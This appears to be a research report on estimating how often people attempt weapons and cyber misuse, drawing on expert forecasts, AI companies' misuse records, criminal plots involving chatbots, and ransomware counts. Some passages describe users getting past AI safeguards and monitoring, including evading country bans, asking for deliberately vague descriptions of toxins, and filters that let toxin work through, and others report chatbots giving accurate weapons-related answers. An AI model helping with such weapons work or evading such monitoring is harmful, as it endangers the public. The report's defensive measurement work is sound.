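*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. This is arguable for the chemical attack, because al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2007, and the survey did not define "major" or "numerous" or specify whether deaths from the explosion would count.

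The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If all four outcomes are zero, the ten-year averages score 0.11. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25, and answering 1 percent would have scored 0.0001.

That comparison makes the experts look worse than they were. If the four risks were independent, the ten-year averages imply this chance of seeing no attack at all:

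0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 = 0.20

Lugar warned that the risks are not independent and put the combined chance of an attack at up to 70 percent, which leaves a 30 percent chance of a decade without one. An outcome with a 20 to 30 percent chance is only weak evidence against a forecast. The second decade without an attack is stronger evidence. The experts did not forecast that decade, but if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of two such decades in a row would have been between 4 and 9 percent. The most likely explanation is that the estimates were too high, though luck and better security may have played a part.

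Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, calling them poor predictors partly because so few answered zero. But a person who says 20 percent isn't wrong just because nothing happens. Booker and colleagues also make a calculation error that weakens their case against the experts. They give a 0.82 chance of no chemical attack in ten years and the same chance of no radiological attack, but their own formula gives 0.74 and 0.67.

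The breakdown of the answers is more useful. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of the 79 respondents chose a figure in the fifties, while only one chose a figure in the forties and one in the sixties. Many of the 13 probably wrote "50 percent" to mean they had no idea. Another four said a nuclear attack was certain. These 17 people contributed at least 13 of the 29 percentage points in the average, so the average depends heavily on people who were plainly wrong or may not have had a number in mind.

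The selection of respondents could also have pushed the answers up. The journalist Carl Bialik argued at the time that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons and stated that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and 105 of them used or mentioned the results without rejecting the method.

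### Why two nuclear estimates differ by a factor of 100 million

Forecasters can also break the problem into steps, but this doesn't necessarily bring their estimates closer together. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism differ by a factor of up to a billion. In 2006 the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn estimated a 29 percent chance of an attack within a decade, or about 3.4 percent a year. Two years later the political scientist John Mueller arrived at one in three billion.

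Mueller's figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Downes and Hobbs list it as an annual probability, which is correct only if somebody tries about once a year. This difference hardly affects the comparison with Bunn's estimate. At Mueller's chance of success, terrorists would have to make about 100 million attempts a year to produce Bunn's annual risk, so almost all of the disagreement is about how likely an attempt is to succeed.

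Mueller listed 20 hurdles and assumed that a group has a one-in-three chance of clearing each, which gives a one in 3.5 billion chance of clearing them all. With a one-in-two chance at each hurdle the result is one in a million, and with four in five it is one in 87. Nobody has data that could reliably distinguish between these chances per hurdle, yet the result varies across them by a factor of millions. The hurdles are also unlikely to be independent. A group that has cleared the first ten is evidently competent and well funded, so its chance at the eleventh should be higher than the average group's.

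Bunn's inputs also rest on little evidence. Downes and Hobbs report that he put the chance of an attempt to buy nuclear material on the black market at about 30 percent a year, and the chance of success at 20 percent. He based both on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both tried this and failed. The reactor analysts' method for events that have never been observed, applied to a chance of success, adds half a success and half a failure to the record. With no successes in two tries, that gives 0.5/3, or 17 percent, so Bunn's 20 percent is reasonable. But the 90 percent credible interval runs from 0.1 to 57 percent.

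Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning that the data are too thin to support any meaningful probability. They would use models to find out where experts disagree and direct research there. This works well on their own example, where it shows that another study of terrorists' intentions would do little to settle the disagreement between Bunn and Mueller. But their comparison with an alien invasion goes too far, because there are some data on attempts, though they are poor. Two groups are known to have sought nuclear material.

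### What the experts know

Forecasts would add most to the counts if the forecasters had seen secret files, but few of the people in these surveys are likely to have had access to current ones. The Lugar survey excluded officials then serving in the US administration. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited biology faculty, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. These recruits know a great deal about whether a novice could make a virus, but they have no obvious advantage in judging how many novices want to. The specialists who estimated how often large pipe breaks occur at least had service records and models of how cracks grow.

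Experts are better placed to judge how a change in technology alters the chance of success, but their record here is mixed. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. In the Active Site trial, the virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them, compared with the superforecasters' 8 and 16 percent. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament also generally gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than experts did, so the estimate depends on which group one believes.

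Waiting for the outcome will not settle it. The Lugar forecasts could be tested within twenty years because they were high. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 0.3 percent annual risk of an epidemic and another gives 1.5 percent. After a century without one, the record would favour the lower forecast by odds of only 3.4 to 1:

0.997¹⁰⁰ / 0.985¹⁰⁰ = 0.74 / 0.22 = 3.4

It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1, which is far from conclusive.

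Researchers can instead score forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner. The 15 people who best predicted the result of the Active Site trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent before learning the result and 0.10 percent afterward, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 percent for the whole group. But skill at predicting what novices do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting how many people want to kill. Researchers could test forecasts about intent more fairly by asking how many people prosecutors will charge over ricin next year, since those cases are common enough to show within a few years who forecasts well.

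## What AI companies' records show about attempted misuse

Forecasters have to guess how many people want to kill on a large scale, but AI companies can see when some of these people ask their models for help. Company records could therefore provide a list of suspects that, unlike terrorism databases, does not depend on an arrest, an informer or an injury. So far the companies have published only a few totals, in different units and for different groups of users.

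### Police referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users. Software scans users' activity and flags some of it. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

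OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many of these led to arrests, how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters or how many users it had screened. One of the two news reports it linked to concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. The referrals evidently include ordinary violence, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any involved a plan to cause mass death.

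Public user counts allow a rough estimate of the referral rate. According to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Over three months, that is 200 million user-years, so 200 referrals come to about one per million user-years. If the number of users has grown since, the rate is lower. Righetti's central rate for attempts to start an epidemic, among people without a science degree, is a hundred times lower still. That gap is unsurprising if most referrals concern threats to a few people.

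The requirement of imminent harm also makes referrals a poor measure of slow projects. Someone who spends a year learning to grow a virus may be far more dangerous than someone who threatens a neighbour tonight, but the threat fits the rule better. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, however, and a user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a date to be referred.

The threshold for referring users to the police can change too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. If the company has lowered its threshold since the shooting, referrals will have risen even if its users are no more violent than before.

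### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

The best-known figure on weapons comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in July 2026 that "hundreds" of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said that it refers such cases when it considers the danger credible, so it presumably did not think these users were dangerous, though it may have been wrong.

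These users had gone as far as asking for help. Experts who reviewed the exchanges found some of ChatGPT's answers accurate. Accuracy affects an attacker's chance of success but isn't evidence of what the users intended. People have sent similar requests to other companies' chatbots, and according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), it is unclear whether they were would-be attackers or were testing the systems.

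The period these requests cover is also uncertain. Pearl dates them to "last summer", while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that they have arrived *since* last summer. If there were 300 users, the first reading gives about 1,200 users a year and the second about 300.

If the estimate of 300 users a year is right and one in a hundred of them went on to prepare an attack, that would be three people, close to the four or so biological events that the Maryland database records in an average year. If one in ten did, that would be 30 people, and the database would be missing most of them. Nobody has published evidence on the actual share.

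### The 832 hacking accounts

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has released more detailed figures on hackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The paper covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. In 560 accounts (67 percent), the user developed malicious software, which is a step in preparing an attack. In 54 accounts (6.5 percent), the user had Claude help with moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which normally happens once an attack is under way.

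Many of these users therefore did more than ask questions, so they are more likely to have been attempting misuse than the people who asked about poisons. But they were attempting cyberattacks of all kinds, and the published figures do not show how many, if any, were aiming for catastrophic damage.

Guru and colleagues chose these 832 accounts from a larger set because there was enough detail to classify them, so 832 is not the total number of hackers Anthropic caught. The size of the larger set is not public. An account that Anthropic closes after three messages leaves little to classify, so the sample probably favours people who got a lot done before the ban. Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts from January to June 2025 on its transparency page, and 1.1 million in the previous six months on an earlier page (Anthropic, 2025), but these totals cover every kind of violation.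 Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell whether the fall reflects fewer hackers, fewer spammers or a change in enforcement.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They conclude that more people are using AI for dangerous operations, though they say better detection may explain part of the increase. They may be right, but the share would also rise if the number of risky accounts stayed the same and the number of other accounts fell. For example, 100 risky accounts make up 33 percent of 300 accounts but 56 percent of 179. The counts for each half and the number of accounts screened would help show whether dangerous use grew.

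### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases. Three concern research on chikungunya, bird flu and the virus family that includes smallpox, and two concern venoms and toxins. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical, so the count of five in nine months can't be used to estimate how often people attempt biological misuse.

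The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They had got around the company's ban on users in certain countries, but this is weak evidence about their aims, because a scientist in one of those countries who wanted help with a cancer drug would have to break the same rule. The venom project's stated goals were medical and included finding new painkillers.

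Other details are more worrying. The chikungunya project involved changes that could make the virus more dangerous, and the work was to take place at a military research institute. In one of the toxin projects, the scientist told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports. The vagueness could have been meant to hide a weapons programme or to protect a laboratory's unpublished results. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

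These cases could therefore add zero to five attempts to a count. Any that qualify might belong to government programmes, which make attempts at their own rate and have far more resources than the individuals and small groups in Righetti's model.

Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often amateurs, because skilled actors know how to make their work look innocent. If so, company records are least informative about capable actors, who pose the greatest risk of catastrophe. The argument is plausible, but it does not help estimate how many such actors there are, because a biologist with a hidden harmful purpose may send exactly the same questions as any other biologist.

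Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This figure at least covers a definite period, but multiplying it by 12 would not give a yearly frequency, because the same project can be active in more than one month. If 35 projects are active at any time, about 12 start each year if each lasts three years, and about 420 if each lasts one month.

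| Record | Period | Count | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police referrals by OpenAI (Rijo) | July–September 2026 | More than 200 referrals | Unknown, probably mixed |
| Questions about poisons and biological weapons (Pearl) | Summer 2025, or since then | "Hundreds" of users | Request for help |
| Accounts banned for hacking (Guru and colleagues) | March 2025–March 2026 | 832 accounts | Mostly preparation, some use |
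| Selected biological cases (Anthropic) | December 2025–August 2026 | 5 cases | Request for help with research, intent unknown |
| Search of state-linked activity (Anthropic) | 30 days | About 35 research efforts | Mostly none |

### How 100 flagged accounts can mean 5 attackers or 500

To get from flagged accounts to people, an analyst needs at least two more numbers. One is the share of flags that are correct, and the other is the share of serious actors that the company detects:

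serious actors = flagged accounts × share of flags that are correct / share of serious actors detected

Imagine two companies that each flag 100 accounts in a year. At the first, 96 of the flags are false alarms, and the company detects 80 percent of the serious actors on its service. At the second, half of the flags are false alarms, and the company detects only 10 percent of the serious actors. The totals are

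100 × 0.04 / 0.8 = 5

100 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 500

Both companies could truthfully announce that they had flagged 100 accounts, although one has a hundred times as many serious actors as the other.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when few users are attackers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are preparing an attack. The software flags 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Human reviewers can remove many of these mistakes. If they dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and keep all 90 real cases, nearly half of the remaining flags will be correct. Reviewers who see only the text may not do that well.

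The share of serious actors that a company detects is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many it missed. The share also depends on what the company is looking for. Anthropic designed its biology filter to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the filter let through most of the work in the venom and toxin cases, and a count of blocked requests would have left out nearly all of it. Detection can also depend on luck. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, and without that lead OpenAI might have found the scammers later or not at all.

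The formula also assumes that each person has one account. In the smallpox-family case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One user can also have many accounts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused a single Chinese AI company of sending it almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Some banned users also return, and a tally of bans would count them again each time. The operators of one service in the biological cases regained access within days. OpenAI has instead reported totals for whole networks, and had disrupted 40 by October 2025 according to the website LLMBase, but the number of people in a network can vary from a couple to hundreds.

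Finally, each company sees only its own users. Adding the companies' figures together could therefore count someone three times if they asked three chatbots the same question. The total would also leave out people who only download a model and run it at home, who may include the most careful ones.

### Figures that would make the counts usable

OpenAI has shown that a company can publish a rate on a sensitive subject. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, ABC7 Bay Area reported. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. An earlier edition explains that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content. The page gives no corresponding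 total for weapons.

A useful count of weapons cases would give the number of people at each of the five stages, merging linked accounts and separating chemical, biological and cyber cases. It would include how many users the company screened. It would also show when the company changed its detection rules, so that readers could tell an increase in misuse from an increase in detection.

Companies could estimate how many flags are false alarms by having a second team review a random sample without knowing the first team's verdict. Appeals are a weak substitute because many innocent users may never appeal and the company is judging its own decisions. Anthropic received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 and reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3 percent of the appeals.

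Outside testers could measure a company's detection rate by opening accounts and acting out invented plots. If the company caught 60 of 100 such accounts, its detection rate for that kind of behaviour would be about 60 percent, give or take ten points. Real plotters may behave differently, so court cases would be a valuable check. If 20 people were convicted over poison plots after using the company's chatbot, and the company had flagged eight of them before their arrest, that would suggest a detection rate of 40 percent. The analyst would have to leave out anyone the police found through the company's referral, because the company had necessarily flagged those people already.

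OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't said which figures it will include. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of banned accounts.

Legislators could require such figures. As of July 2026, no US federal law required AI companies to report questions about making weapons, according to CybersecAsia. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a 24-hour limit and draws on the reporting rules for nuclear power, aviation and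 risky biological research. Under this proposal, a company would have to explain in writing, before releasing a model, why the model does not endanger national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that explanation would count as an incident.

That definition suits Ortega's purpose of finding and repairing failures quickly, but it would produce a poor count of attempts. When a model refuses to help a would-be poisoner, the refusal supports the company's claim that its safeguards work, so there may be nothing to report. The equivalent rule for a nuclear plant would record failures of the emergency generators but not the losses of offsite power they are there to cover. Each company would also write its own safety case, so the same event could be an incident at one company and not at another. To measure attempts, a law would have to cover blocked requests and use one definition for all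 companies.

European law already requires companies to report some moderation data, but it was not written to measure attempted misuse of AI. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of the company's chatbot, and Anthropic says the official template does not always suit such a service.

### Privacy, security and motives

Many users do not want companies to read their conversations. The journalist Al-Sibai described an angry public reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it scans chats and may report users to the police. Publishing totals from reviews that already take place would intrude little further on users' privacy. Improving those totals could intrude more, because a company has to keep data to recognise a returning user or notice a project spread over several months. Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires keeping some data.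 Where numbers are small, a company could publish a range instead of an exact count so that nobody can identify, for example, the only virologist in a country.

Publishing detection rates also creates a security risk. Attackers would learn from a published rate of 30 percent that they have a good chance of escaping notice, and they could compare several companies' rates to choose a service. Companies could instead give the exact figures to a regulator and publish only a pooled, industry-wide figure after a one-year delay. A risk analyst would lose some detail but could still correct the total for missed cases.

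The objection that the companies can't be trusted is harder to answer. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police about the suspect in the Canadian shooting. OpenAI denies this. Companies have a reason to report few dangerous users if they fear lawsuits, and many if they want stricter rules for their competitors. Anthropic argues that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, and the biological cases it cites support that conclusion, but Anthropic selected those cases.

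Compulsory reporting would not remove these incentives, and it could give companies a new reason to search less, because a company that searches harder will find more misuse and look more dangerous than a careless competitor. If outside testers published the share of planted accounts that each company caught, or gave it to a regulator, a low count from a company that had barely searched would no longer be mistaken for a sign of little misuse.

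## Criminal cases in which attackers used chatbots

A criminal case is usually better evidence of intent than a conversation flagged by an AI company, because police who arrest a suspect can search the home, question friends and look for weapons. But criminal cases are worse evidence of how often people attempt misuse, since they include only people who carried out an attack or were caught beforehand.

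### Twelve plots in 22 months

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has compiled a list of violent plots that involved generative AI, which produces text or images on request. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which ICCT published on 28 October 2026, covers terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The list includes only plots in which AI had an operational role, such as helping somebody prepare an attack. ICCT left out propaganda, which many extremists already use AI to produce.

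The article first gives the number of plots as "at least eleven" and then analyses twelve. Both statements can be true, and twelve is the better figure for a calculation because it is the number ICCT analysed. The period is 1.82 years long, so the rate is

12 / 1.82 = 6.6 plots a year

Counting eleven plots instead of twelve would give a rate of 6.0 a year. This choice matters less than random variation, since the 90 percent interval for a count of twelve is 3.8 to 10.7 plots a year.

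In the cases with public details, attackers mostly used chatbots for research, especially on explosives. At least three people carried out attacks after using a chatbot. Two were the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers, both described below. The third was a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, allegedly after using a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

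The worldwide rate must be higher than 6.6 a year. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. ICCT also cites Cambridge University researchers' interviews with militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they used chatbots "a lot", partly to make their explosive devices more powerful. War zones produce few court records, so a list of criminal cases will miss most of this activity.

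### What the police allege and what anyone has proved

In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police disclosed that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He died at the scene, so no court has examined the evidence, but nobody disputes that he carried out the bombing.

Four months later, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to federal court documents quoted in My Privacy Blog's *The dark side of conversational AI*, records from an AI chat application show that he had researched explosives. This is the government's account, and it was never tested at trial because his alleged accomplice died in custody. The chat records are still fairly strong evidence that Bartkus asked a chatbot about explosives,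 but much weaker evidence that he needed its answers.

The police announced the Montreal case at a much earlier stage, before they had laid charges (Global News, *Montreal youth accused of using AI to plot school attack*). Canada's federal police arrested a teenager on 21 August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, after a tip from the FBI (Rowe 2026, *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI*). They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning" of an attack. ICCT opens its article with this case, which shows that a plot can attract an analyst's attention early in an investigation. If prosecutors drop such a case, it should be removed from the count.

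Police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man on 18 October 2026 over messages he sent to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that he allegedly told Claude he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Interpol had flagged the conversations. Prosecutors told the court that he intended to start murdering people and that releasing him could be "catastrophic". His lawyer said the messages were an outburst caused by stress, after he had tried to get Claude's help with an ear infection.

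The charge in Sydney was using a phone or internet service to menace, harass or offend, which does not require preparation for an attack. A conviction would therefore show only expressed interest, not an attempt. Australia is outside ICCT's region, so the case does not affect the count of twelve, but a worldwide list with a looser rule for inclusion would count it alongside the Las Vegas bombing.

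### Twelve plots as a share of the total

Calculating the share of plots that involve AI requires a count of all plots. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives one for the European Union. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counts incidents in the United States for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism.

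| Region and source | 2024 | 2025 | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (Europol) | 58 | 45 | 22 completed, 3 failed, 20 foiled |
| United States (Zoschak and Keneally) | 58 | 74 | 39 attacks, 35 disrupted plots |
| Total | 116 | 119 | |

Dividing 6.6 AI-involved plots a year by 119 gives a share of 5.5 percent. ICCT's region includes Britain and Canada, which the table leaves out, and its period includes most of 2026, when more people were using chatbots. Both differences inflate the share.

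The American and European totals also use different criteria. Europol counts only what member states classify as terrorism, while Zoschak and Keneally include seven attacks driven by personal grievances and 32 incidents with no clear motive. Counting only their other 35 incidents lowers the total to 80 and raises the AI share to 8 percent. If we also allow for chance variation in the count of twelve, the share could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 percent.

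Europol's 45 may itself undercount attempts. Member states reported 20 foiled attacks but 66 arrests on suspicion of planning or preparing one. Some of those arrested presumably shared a plot, and police may have caught others before their plans were definite enough to count as a foiled attack. The 66 arrests may therefore be a better measure of attempts than the 20 foiled attacks.

A larger error could come from plots in which chatbot use went unrecorded. If 30 percent of plotters used a chatbot, but investigators found and disclosed this in only one case out of five, the recorded share would be 6 percent, which is about the share in the real lists. Police have little reason to search for chatbot records when they already have a weapon and a confession, and they may not disclose what they find until the trial.

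Chatbot use can also lead to a plotter's arrest, which raises the share of recorded plots that involve AI. Consider a hypothetical 100 plots, 20 of which involve a chatbot. If AI companies' monitoring helps the authorities uncover 16 of those 20, while they uncover only 40 of the other 80, the record will contain 56 plots. AI will be involved in 29 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of all plots. Nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger.

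### When a chatbot is present but changes nothing

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise in cases in which attackers used chatbots. One would expect a rise as chatbots become more popular, even if AI had no effect on terrorism. Suppose 100 people each plot one attack every year and use chatbots at the same rate as the general public. If that rate rises from 10% to 50% over a few years, the number of plots involving AI will rise from 10 to 50 a year, while the total number of plots stays at 100.

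About a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT every week in October 2025, and the proportion was presumably higher in Europe and North America. A recorded share of 5 or 8 percent therefore doesn't suggest that plotters are unusually likely to use chatbots.

For a risk estimate, AI matters only if it makes a difference to the outcome:

extra attacks caused by AI = attacks involving AI × share that would not have happened without it

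The second factor is very hard to learn from a criminal case, because we would have to know what the attacker would have done otherwise. A special forces soldier may already have known a good deal about explosives, and could have looked up the rest. In September 2025, according to Europol, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a public figure, and were discovered through their internet searches. They had the same questions as the bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, but their searches are not good evidence that search engines caused the plot.

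AI might also affect whether a person wants to attack at all. Jaswant Singh Chail discussed killing the Queen with a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend before he was arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. A British court later jailed him for treason. OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), an AI-generated news summary, reports that a 17-year-old arrested in France over planned attacks said ChatGPT had influenced both his radicalisation and his planning, and that his lawyer said the same. The French case provides direct testimony that AI had an effect, but a defendant has an obvious reason to put some of the blame on a chatbot.

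Overall totals are of little use for detecting whether AI has led to more plots. The yearly total of recorded plots in the European Union and the United States rose from 116 to 119 as chatbots spread, and Zoschak and Keneally say that better methods of finding incidents may explain some of the American increase. If plots arrive independently, the difference between two such years would vary by about 15 by chance alone. Even if AI had caused all 6.6 plots a year on ICCT's list, the effect would be too small to detect in these totals.

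Attackers' choice of weapon is slightly more informative. If chatbots had made difficult attacks much easier, lone attackers would probably have moved towards more complicated weapons. Of the 12 attacks that lone actors completed in the European Union in 2025, nine used a blade, which requires no help from a chatbot, and the others used a gun, a vehicle and an improvised incendiary device. These attacks show no sign of a shift, but they are few, come from a single year and cannot reflect the effects of models released since.

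### Is there a chemical or biological case?

None of the cases above involved a chemical or biological weapon. The closest recent case is in Quebec City, where police arrested a 24-year-old man in September 2026 over an alleged plan for a chemical attack on behalf of the Islamic State. *Quebec City man accused of planning a chemical attack to benefit* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports allegations that he communicated with the group's members online and took steps to carry out an attack, but no allegation that he used AI.

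None of these prosecutions involved both a chatbot and such a weapon. A thorough search of court files might still find one that did, since police seldom explain in early statements how a suspect did the research. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) considers how chatbots could speed up toxin plots and cites biosecurity experts who got detailed suggestions from public models. Such tests, including a test of more than 130 models described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, measure how models respond, not how often people attempt misuse.

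If there really was no such case in Europe and North America during ICCT's 22 months, the rule that adds half an event to an empty record gives

0.5 / 1.82 = 0.27 a year

The 90 percent credible interval runs from about one case every 900 years to 1.1 cases a year. This rate would cover only plots that the authorities discovered and knew involved a chatbot.

The lists of ordinary plots are more useful as a check on other estimates. Righetti's central rate for people without a science degree is 0.01 serious attempts to start an epidemic per million person-years. At that rate, the roughly 790 million people in the European Union and the United States would make about eight attempts a year, or one for every 15 recorded plots and attacks of any kind. Europol names the method in 41 of the 45 attacks it lists, and none of those was chemical or biological. Righetti's rate is too high unless nearly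 all such attempts end before anyone notices.

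## Cybercrime, where attempts are common enough to count

Cybercrime is the misuse of AI that most resembles the nuclear case. Thousands of attacks are discovered every year, the same gangs attack repeatedly, and victims, investigators and criminals all leave separate records. Chance has little effect on totals this large. The standard error was 18 percent for 32 losses of offsite power, but it is under 2 percent for the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025. The larger uncertainty is about which attacks get recorded.

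### Three counts of ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Fraud accounted for about 85 percent of the losses. Ransomware victims reported losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI warns that this figure is too low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims don't report an amount. The complaint count also omits victims who went straight to an FBI field office or told nobody.

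Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from almost a hundred contributors worldwide, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, meaning that data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. Ransomware was involved in 48 percent of the breaches, or about 10,600. The contributors are not a random sample. Verizon also examines more cases every year, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more crime.

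A third count comes from trackers, which follow the gangs' announcements as well as public reports. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite one tracker that recorded about 2,500 attacks in the first three months of 2025 and another that recorded 600 to 800 a month. These figures imply 7,000 to 10,000 a year. The counts may include victims that gangs invented to look successful, and they may miss firms that paid promptly, which gangs have little reason to name.

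The overlap between these records could help estimate how many attacks are missing from both. This method hardly works for terrorist plots, because most lists of plots depend on an arrest. But a ransomware victim can enter the FBI's files by complaining and a tracker's list because the gang announced the attack. If a third of the American victims who complained were also on a tracker's list, the total number of American victims would be about three times the number on that list. This estimate would probably be too low, because firms that have already been named publicly have less reason to avoid complaining to the FBI, which would increase the overlap.

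All three counts consist mainly of attacks that succeeded at least in part. Murray and colleagues also found a figure of 493 million ransomware *attempts* in 2022, about 50,000 times the trackers' yearly total. If that were right, each of the roughly 3,000 people they think carry out such attacks would have made 450 attempts a day. The figure probably includes every automated probe or malicious email. Modeling risk requires the number of times a gang set out to break into a particular victim, which lies somewhere between the trackers' counts and the 493 million, but nobody publishes it.

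The attacks are also linked, because one weak supplier can expose many customers at once, much as one grid failure cut power to nine nuclear plants in 2003. In Verizon's data, 48 percent of breaches involved a third party such as a software supplier.

Counts of AI use are even less reliable. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, about 2 percent of the total, with losses of $893 million, but victims who didn't realise that a voice or an email was artificial could not have mentioned AI. Verizon (2026) notes in its press release that its data predate the latest advances in AI models.

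### Nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the organisation SaferAI, used records like these to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. Their basic formula is

harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first two terms together give the frequency of attempts. They are separate because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing gangs work faster, and these problems have different remedies. Arresting a gang stops all its attempts but does little to keep new people from starting.

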